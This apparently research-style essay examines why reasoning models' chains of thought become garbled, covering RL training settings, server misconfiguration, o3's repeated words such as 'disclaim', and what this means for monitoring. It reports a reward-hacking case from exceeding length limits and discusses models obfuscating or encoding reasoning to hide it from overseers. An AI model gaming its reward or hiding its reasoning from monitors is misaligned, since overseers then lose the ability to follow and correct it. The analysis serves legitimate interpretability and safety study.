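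DeepSeek regularly replaces the reference model, which avoids the stagnation that Skywork saw. But if the model being trained starts producing garbled tokens between two replacements, the next reference model will produce them too, and the penalty for diverging from the reference will then discourage the trained model from dropping them.

DeepSeek also set the clipping range for R1's first stage to 10, where 0.2 is usual. The lower limit is then 1 − 10, or −9, which has no effect because a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative. The upper limit lets a token become 11 times as likely before the incentive to raise its probability further stops. A token that reached the upper limit after every batch of rollouts would become a million times as likely in 6 batches, compared with 76 at the usual setting. However, a tail token would rarely appear often enough for this to happen.

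The choice makes more sense given DeepSeek's update schedule. DeepSeek generates 8,192 responses at once, splits them into 16 parts and updates the model once on each. By the last part, the model has changed 15 times since it wrote the responses, so many ratios may have moved well away from 1. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that too low a limit cuts off the gradient for a significant number of tokens and that too high a limit can make training unstable.

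### Long failures and the token-level loss

A response that becomes nonsensical or repetitive often continues until it reaches the length limit. How strongly training discourages such responses depends on how the loss averages over tokens.

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens within each response, then over the responses. A token in a 10,000-token response therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. The token-level loss, which *Nemotron-Cascade* credits to DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens instead, so every token counts equally.

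Suppose seven rollouts have 1,000 tokens each, and an eighth degenerates into gibberish, runs to 10,000 tokens and fails. Each token of the long rollout has a weight of 1/80,000 under the original loss and 1/17,000 under the token-level loss, so training penalizes the gibberish about 4.7 times as strongly. The weight of each token in the short rollouts falls by slightly more than half, from 1/8,000 to 1/17,000.

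If the long rollout contains garble but still reaches the right answer, the change also makes training reinforce the garble 4.7 times as strongly. Liu, Yang and colleagues wanted the change to reward longer reasoning more, because they consider it important for hard problems. Skywork and both NVIDIA projects use the token-level loss.

Developers must also decide what to do with responses that hit the length limit before giving an answer. A common approach, overlong filtering, ignores them in training because a good solution may have run out of space. As a result, training does not penalize any nonsense they contain.

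Skywork's tests show how a model can exploit the exclusion of overlong responses from training. At the start, about 40% of responses exceeded the limit of 8,000 tokens. When He and colleagues left these responses out of both the update and the calculation of the group's average, the share over the limit kept growing. Accuracy among the finished responses rose, but overall accuracy fell. The team calls this "a form of reward hacking" and penalizes overlong responses in its final recipe.

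AceReason-Nemotron reports that the effect of filtering out responses that exceed the length limit depends on the limit. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were initially too long, and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 it lowered scores from 71.4% to 70.2% on AIME 2024 and from 48.0% to 45.1% on the newer set of programming problems. When the limit is generous, a response that exceeds it is more likely to contain reasoning that has gone wrong, so penalizing it is more often appropriate.

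### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Late in a run, text can break down because the model being trained differs from the one that wrote the rollouts, a problem that has little to do with the chosen temperature or entropy bonus. The theory behind the update assumes that the two models are the same. *Nemotron-Cascade* makes one update per batch so that this holds and the ratio between their probabilities is exactly 1.

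The first is numerical. Developers usually generate rollouts with software built for speed and compute the updates with other software. Even with the same weights, the two can round numbers differently and produce slightly different scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the sampler's score for one token is 0.1 higher than the trainer's. If the trainer gives that token a probability of 99.9%, the sampler's probability is only 0.01% higher in relative terms, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If it is a tail token, the sampler draws it 10.5% more often than the trainer's probability implies.

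The relative error is therefore about a thousand times as large for the rare token, and rare tokens also receive the largest updates. Errors also add up over a long response. If the log-probabilities of 10,000 tokens each differ by about 0.01 in random directions, the total typically differs by about 1, which means the two programs' probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of nearly three. When the trainer uses only its own probabilities, it calculates a ratio of 1 and does not detect the difference.

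Truncation creates the second gap. With a top-p of 0.95, the sampler gives discarded tokens a probability of zero and makes the remaining ones up to about 5% more likely. Unless the trainer applies the same cut, it still assigns the discarded tokens some probability. Those tokens never appear in a rollout, so its success or failure can't reinforce or penalize them. They can then appear when someone uses the model without truncation.

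A test at T = 1 with the full vocabulary would reveal a leftover tail of unlikely tokens if it damaged the answers. Skywork tests its models this way, and its 32-billion-parameter model solved 82.2% of the AIME 2024 problems. NVIDIA tested AceReason-Nemotron at T = 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which would hide most of such a tail.

The third gap arises when training makes several updates from one batch, so later updates use text written by an older version of the model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues measured the effect of this delay. With one update per batch, entropy declined gradually and test scores kept rising. With two or four, entropy fell to very low values within a few training steps, and test scores no longer improved consistently.

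More updates per batch also meant fewer problems per update, so the team ran a second comparison with the number of problems per update held equal, once at 32 and once at 16. The models trained only on fresh text avoided the early collapse and ended with higher scores both times, so old text was the likely cause. He et al. note that training on old text is becoming harder to avoid, because some training systems generate text and update the model at the same time to save time.

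In these runs the delay reduced entropy, which made the text more uniform. The team added a bonus to counter this. With the bonus, entropy was unstable at four updates per batch but acceptably stable at one or two, so a developer who saw only the four-update run could easily blame the bonus.

Developers could separate these causes by recording both programs' probabilities for every sampled token. If the gap between the probabilities widened before the text deteriorated, and widened most for rare tokens, numerical disagreement would be a likely cause. Developers could then test this with a second run at the same temperature, matching the two programs' arithmetic more closely.

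### Rewards for staying in one language

None of the settings described so far measures whether a reasoning trace is readable, and training on human preferences mostly doesn't either. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the model that scores responses for human preference normally receives only the final summary, which follows the reasoning. DeepSeek's helpfulness score also covers only the summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its safety score covers the whole response.

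Both developers therefore added a separate reward for language. DeepSeek calculates the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language and adds it directly to the other rewards. One foreign word in a 1,000-word trace lowers the language reward by 0.001.

The effect of losing 0.001 of reward depends on the other rollouts in the group. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, it changes the advantage by only about 0.002. But if all 16 are correct and only one contains a foreign word, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. A tiny entropy bonus could decide between correct rollouts in the same way in the SPAR team's set-up. The language reward therefore has the most effect on problems where the model's answers are all right or all wrong, and there training can reduce the use of foreign words without conflicting with the reward for correctness.

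But when all the answers are wrong, the same calculation reinforces 15 wrong solutions for staying in one language. This may contribute to the loss of accuracy, which *DeepSeek-R1* calls "a slight degradation" without giving a number in the main text. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output more readable.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for successive versions of the model, but they don't isolate the effect of the language reward. After the first stage with that reward, the model solved 74.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, but scored 63.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 50.0% for R1-Zero. It had also been through a round of fine-tuning that R1-Zero skipped, and that round alone had lowered the AIME score to 59.0%.

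In mathematics, Nemotron-Cascade's training gives a reward of −1 to any trace with a token from the wrong language, even if the answer is correct. The developers tried the same value in programming but found that it made the model worse at those tasks, so they changed the reward to 0.

One suggested explanation is that a penalty for mixing languages can lead training to reinforce failed programs because they are in English. Suppose that five of eight rollouts are wrong but entirely in English, and three mix languages. With a penalty of −1, the mean reward is −0.375, and the five wrong programs each get an advantage of +0.77. With the penalty at 0, all eight rewards are equal and nothing changes.

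A rule that penalizes a trace for even one foreign token may also reduce garbling in general. If half of all stray tokens were foreign, a trace with ten stray tokens would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping the penalty. The model could avoid the penalty by giving more probability to its likeliest tokens, which would also remove stray English words and code.

That protection is indirect and would not extend to nonsense the model has already learned to favour. The Korean syllable and the Thai word in Carrie's trace would count against the trace under either rule. "DataURL" and the "FFFFFF" with which the SPAR team's model began a sentence might both pass as English, because a detector that looks for foreign scripts would find only Latin letters in them.

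## Garbled reasoning in released models

Garbling matters most in released models, because people use them and monitor their traces. It is also hardest to explain there, because the model may have learned to write a nonsense word in training, the word may have been sampled by chance, or the company hosting the model may have misconfigured it.

### Fourteen models on science questions

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the answer choices removed to make them harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

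GPT-4o scored the traces in chunks of about 5,000 characters, with higher scores for less legible text. In one example, R1 had to work out how many organic products form when a labelled bromobenzene reacts with sodium amide. The trace opens with ordinary sentences, which scored 1. A later chunk containing "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" scored 5. Near the end, a chunk that scored 8 contains "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts" but still gives an answer of 2.

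"Sibelius" appears where the second half of "benzyne" should be. After writing "benz" in this discussion, a model should be almost certain how the word ends, so the composer's name looks more like an unlikely continuation sampled by chance than a learned habit. The SPAR team's Big-Math model, by contrast, produced most of its nonsense at the starts of sentences, where many words are possible.

All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote illegible traces, but they always returned to legible text for the answer. The average scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thinks reinforcement learning likely caused the illegibility.

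Response length makes the comparison with V3 less clear, because traces usually began legibly and became harder to read later. A model that writes short responses would have less opportunity to become illegible, whatever its training. Illegibility was also more common on harder questions, possibly because they led to longer traces.

Stray tokens become more common towards the end of a trace, which suggests that something accumulates, since chance alone would spread them evenly. Jose proposes that each further token takes the model further from the kind of text it was trained on. He also notes that the models became fully coherent again when they wrote the answer, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to handle long text.

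### The same model on another server

Jose reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. His requests went to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions, with three responses to each, but used a host called Novita. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the model's weights in the same reduced 8-bit precision.

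| R1's results | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Novita version was easier to read and more accurate, so Targon's set-up was probably the faulty one. On questions where Targon's responses averaged a score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers and 48% of Novita's were wrong.

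nostalgebraist calls the faulty output "token soup" because it looks almost as if the server had picked tokens uniformly from the vocabulary. It can affect the answer as well as the trace, which would be odd for a habit that the model had learned only for reasoning.

A server fault could produce this effect by disturbing the scores. Suppose a fault adds a random error to every tail token's score. An upward error adds more probability than an equal downward error removes, so the tail grows. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tail's total weight grows by a factor of about e^(σ²/2). In the toy case with 100,000 tail tokens, a σ of 3 would raise the tail's share at T = 1 from 0.1% to about 8%, slightly more than raising the temperature to 1.3 would. A reader who saw only the text could easily attribute the effect to the temperature or the training instead of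 the fault.

Jose accepted that bad set-ups had contaminated his results and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its conclusions. He thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, but he isn't confident of this. DeepSeek itself reported that R1-Zero's output was hard to read. That report doesn't depend on Jose's hosts, but it specifically mentions language mixing, not garbled text.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also reports that illegible reasoning was difficult to reproduce in open models and that using a language model as the judge has limits. In a comment on Jose's post, the same researcher reported that different judges gave inconsistent scores, and that some seemed to penalize Chinese words even when the words made sense in context.

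In the Novita run, only three responses received the run's highest score, 5, and GPT-4o's reasons included complex chemical notation, repetition and unclear phrasing. The passage with "benz Sibelius" also scored 5. Because the same score can reflect such different things, an average score can't show how much garbled text a model writes unless someone also checks the responses.

### Cutting the trace where it becomes illegible

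Jose also tested whether QwQ needed its illegible text. He cut each trace where chunks began to score 6 or more, gave the legible part back to the model and made it answer immediately. The post reports 36% more incorrect answers, and the paper reports a 53% fall in accuracy.

Both figures can be right because they start from different quantities. If QwQ originally got 40.4% of the answers right, a 53% fall would leave 19.0%. Wrong answers would rise from 59.6% to 81.0%, which is an increase of 36%. (This treats every answer as simply right or wrong.)

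One commenter on the post objected that the cut also removes any sensible reasoning after the first illegible passage. If the model writes nonsense, then does the decisive calculation, then writes more nonsense, accuracy will fall even if the nonsense had no effect. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks keep more of the legible text before the cut, but the test still removes everything after it.

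The cut also forces the model to answer from an unfinished trace, which it rarely had to do in training. Jose doubts that stopping mid-sentence caused the drop in accuracy, because the text had few well-formed sentences by that point. He couldn't let the model finish its reasoning because it often wrote at least as much again. Cutting fully legible traces at the same points would be a useful control. If accuracy fell as far, the drop would come from losing part of the reasoning, not from losing garbled text in particular.

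The commenter suggested deleting only the nonsense words and predicted that little would be lost. Jose replied that even capable models struggle to identify which words matter. When he asked a Claude model to explain one strange passage, it responded only that it was confused. Training the model on cleaned traces, as Biddulph proposed, would at least let it adapt to the missing words.

In his other test, Jose left the traces intact and sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question. The average correlation between legibility and correctness was 0.061, so legibility accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others. With 100 responses per question, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.1 in either direction, so many of those differences may be noise.

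This is fairly good evidence that illegible text isn't a superior way of reasoning, because if it were, illegible responses would have been right more often. The illegible text may still help as much as legible reasoning would have. Length also complicates the comparison. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* gave QwQ complete traces and sampled new answers from them. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

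### Decoding temperature and loops

Decoding temperature is the temperature used to run a finished model, which can differ from the one used in training. Jose, in a remark quoted in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, said that a low temperature reduces illegible traces. This would happen if the illegible text came from sampling noise, but also if it were a weak habit learned in training. For example, if training has given a nonsense word a probability of 5% and a sensible word 95%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces the nonsense word's probability to about 0.7%.

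If the habit were strong, with the nonsense word at 60% and the sensible word at 40%, the same change would instead raise the nonsense word to about 66%. At a temperature of zero, the model would write it every time. Running a model at several temperatures can therefore reveal its strongest habits, but weak ones still look like noise.

RLVR seems to make models less sensitive to decoding temperature. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found this for a Qwen model above T = 1. The study also measured perplexity under the original model, using 16 responses from each model to each of two competition problems. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the original model's own responses.

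That result is evidence against a new language in this model. But perplexity averages over a whole response, so it would miss occasional garbled tokens. One token with a probability of 1 in 100 million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only about 2%.

Very low temperatures cause another problem, endless repetition. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid it, as the pages for R1 and QwQ-32B do. The researchers ran nine open reasoning models on competition mathematics at temperatures from 0 to 1 and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

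All the models looped at low temperature, but less as the temperature rose. The smallest Qwen model distilled from R1 looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. If the smaller model had copied its teacher perfectly, it would have looped no more often, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of the looping.

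They explain how such errors can produce a loop. Suppose that in the training text, the writer takes the next step of a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones will learn to give each of the five a probability of about 14%. Restating the fact is then the most likely single choice, so a model that always takes the most probable option will restate it every time. As the model repeats a phrase, the probability it assigns to that phrase rises, which reinforces the loop.

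At T = 1, the same model restates the fact only 30% of the time, so it soon leaves the loop. But raising the temperature doesn't teach it the right step. Four out of five of its steps forward are wrong, so it still needs a longer trace than its teacher.

Harder problems made loops more common. At a temperature of zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. Jose also found more illegible text on harder questions, so both loops and illegible text may be more likely when a model has no clear next step.

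A looping trace is usually legible, but it would do poorly on a score that penalizes repetition. A study that used such a score at several temperatures, without separating the types of defect, could report poor scores at both the lowest and highest temperatures without showing that the low-temperature traces were repetitive and the high-temperature ones garbled.

### The words that o3 repeats

The best-known strange traces come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published excerpts in a paper on scheming. One excerpt contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and others repeat "disclaim" many times in a row.

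Independent sampling noise can't produce this. In the toy case, a stray token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the previous stray token. Random draws would also include other languages and scraps of code, as in Carrie's trace, whereas o3's odd words are mostly ordinary English. The model must therefore give these words a high probability when it writes them.

Noise could still have started a repetition within a trace, since language models tend to repeat themselves and might keep writing "disclaim" after the sampler drew it once by chance. But noise doesn't explain why the same words recur in different traces. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) cites a count in which "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in ordinary text. If ordinary text contained the word once in ten million words, o3 would write it about once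 in 1,200 words.

The decoding temperature therefore can't be the main cause, but the training temperature might have been involved. Some nonsense tokens also recurred across the SPAR team's runs, where high-temperature sampling had produced unusual tokens that training could then reinforce. Once reinforced, such tokens can persist even when the model is sampled at a lower temperature.

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange language, which can act together:

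| Explanation | How the odd words arise | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | They help the model reason more efficiently | Removing them does serious harm, and their frequencies resemble those of a human language |
| Accidental habit | They happened to accompany successful reasoning | Removing them does little or no harm |
| Context refresh | Filler pushes an unproductive line of thought into the past | They come in large blocks, and removing them does some harm |
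| Deliberate obfuscation | They hide the reasoning from people | They are more common when people are likely to be reading |
| Natural drift | Nothing in training keeps the language stable | Penalizing them costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned patterns interfere | They appear mainly on unusual questions |

The evidence is weakest for obfuscation. In o3's reasoning on alignment tests, "marinade" was 6,943 times as frequent as in ordinary text, slightly below its rate on the science questions. If the word served to hide reasoning from overseers, it should have been more common on the alignment tests.

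Compression doesn't explain the repetition well either. Once a reader can predict the next "disclaim", it conveys almost no information. In an informal comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B, traces from the version trained by reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits less entropy in their token frequencies than text from the instruction-tuned version, which is equivalent to using a vocabulary about 40% smaller. Compression should have raised the entropy. The comparison is weak evidence, since answers meant for users contain many varied words that add little meaning, and Qwen3-4B doesn't write like o3.

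Other traces do contain shorthand, but it doesn't always save tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty, drops verbs and shortens animal names in logic puzzles. "Dg" takes two tokens, one more than "Dog". One 92-token passage takes only 89 tokens with the full words restored. The model may be imitating people's hurried notes, in which abbreviations do save effort. It even makes a Chinese spelling mistake typical of someone typing on a phonetic keyboard.

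This shorthand appears at temperature zero, so it isn't sampling noise. The length penalty may have made the model write more like a person taking notes, without teaching it a new code. This shorthand may have a different cause from o3's "disclaim disclaim".

Some of o3's odd words are more plausible as private vocabulary than others. In several traces, "watchers" clearly refers to people who might check the model's work. A reader who knows this can understand those sentences, so the term is worth learning for anyone who monitors the model. "Marinade" has no consistent meaning in the published excerpts.

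In one informal test, a user inserted "disclaim", "marinade" and similar words into a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 ignored them and did the task. When the user replaced them with random words, o3 commented on the nonsense, and the words influenced its output. This suggests that o3 has learned to ignore words like "disclaim" and "marinade" as filler, although it may treat them differently in a prompt than in its own reasoning.

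In a trace that 1a3orn discusses, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, then writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and returns to the task in readable English. The repetition might have helped o3 abandon an unproductive approach, which would fit the context-refresh explanation, or o3 might have been stuck in a loop and escaped by chance. Distinguishing these explanations would require sampling many continuations with and without the repeated block.

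If odd language in a model's reasoning came only from natural drift, the developer should be able to penalize it without reducing accuracy. DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced accuracy, which 1a3orn counts as evidence against drift as a complete explanation. But that reward can also reinforce wrong answers written in a single language, so some of the loss may be a side effect of how DeepSeek applied it.

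Comparing versions of o3 from different points in training is more informative than any of these arguments. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the scheming paper, has since said that traces from before o3's safety training contain much less of the repetition, although they already use some words with unusual meanings. He attributes most of the repetition to the safety training, in which OpenAI trained directly on the text of traces. If he is right, rewards for correct answers explain at most the unusual meanings, and the "disclaim disclaim" passages that people often cite as evidence of what such rewards do would come mostly from the safety training.

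### Newer models

Developers' reports on later models show no steady trend. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Apollo says the foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English, so most of this is probably language switching. The words were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

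METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published excerpts of GPT-5's reasoning that contain long runs of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed that the dots came in blocks, nearly all of exactly 16, and concluded that either the model wasn't using the dots to count anything or the counting was in text that METR had cut. If GPT-5's vocabulary has a single token for 16 dots, a run of these blocks would be another case of a model repeating the same token.

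Claude's traces were the most legible in Jose's study, but they don't show how a model writes when training rewards only its answers. Anthropic has said that it trained directly on the reasoning of models before Claude 4.5, and that it trained later models on those earlier models' traces before reinforcement learning. Jose also suggests that Claude may have had less reinforcement learning for extended reasoning than competing models.

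More legible text isn't always easier to monitor, as Google DeepMind's remarks on Gemini 4 Argon illustrate. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) lists one way this can happen, encoded reasoning, in which a trace hides information in text that seems readable. A judge that looks for garbled text would give such a trace a good score.

A trace with no strange words can also leave out too much for a monitor to follow. When Roytburg and colleagues gave partial traces to weaker models, the traces from the most accurate and most efficient models helped least. The size of this benefit predicted how well weak monitors could check step-by-step mathematics and logic, but it was less useful for reasoning that depended on facts.

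### Finding a training cause

Developers rarely release versions of a model that differ in only one training setting. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, for example, differ by a run of reinforcement learning that combined a temperature of 1, a weak KL penalty, a particular set of problems and many updates. Comparing the two models' traces, however accurately, couldn't show which of these mattered. The published excerpts of o3's reasoning also aren't a representative sample, because researchers chose some of them for being strange.

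A released model can still help to rule out causes of garbling if its weights are public. A researcher could run a garbled trace through a correctly configured copy of the model and measure the probability of each strange token. If "Sibelius" had a probability of one in 100 million after "benz", the sampler or the server produced it. If the probability was 30%, either the model had learned to produce it or the earlier garble in the trace had made it likely. Removing that garble and measuring the probability again would distinguish between these two explanations.

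Tracing a learned habit to its source requires checkpoints from the training run. Meta's report on CWM, an open model for writing code, has this kind of evidence, which Schoen quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later when "some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially in long software-engineering tasks. This matches what theory predicts for an outcome reward, and a developer could see it only by reading rollouts during training. The quoted passage shows that rewards can reinforce gibberish, but it doesn't compare temperatures, so it's unclear how much a lower temperature would have prevented.
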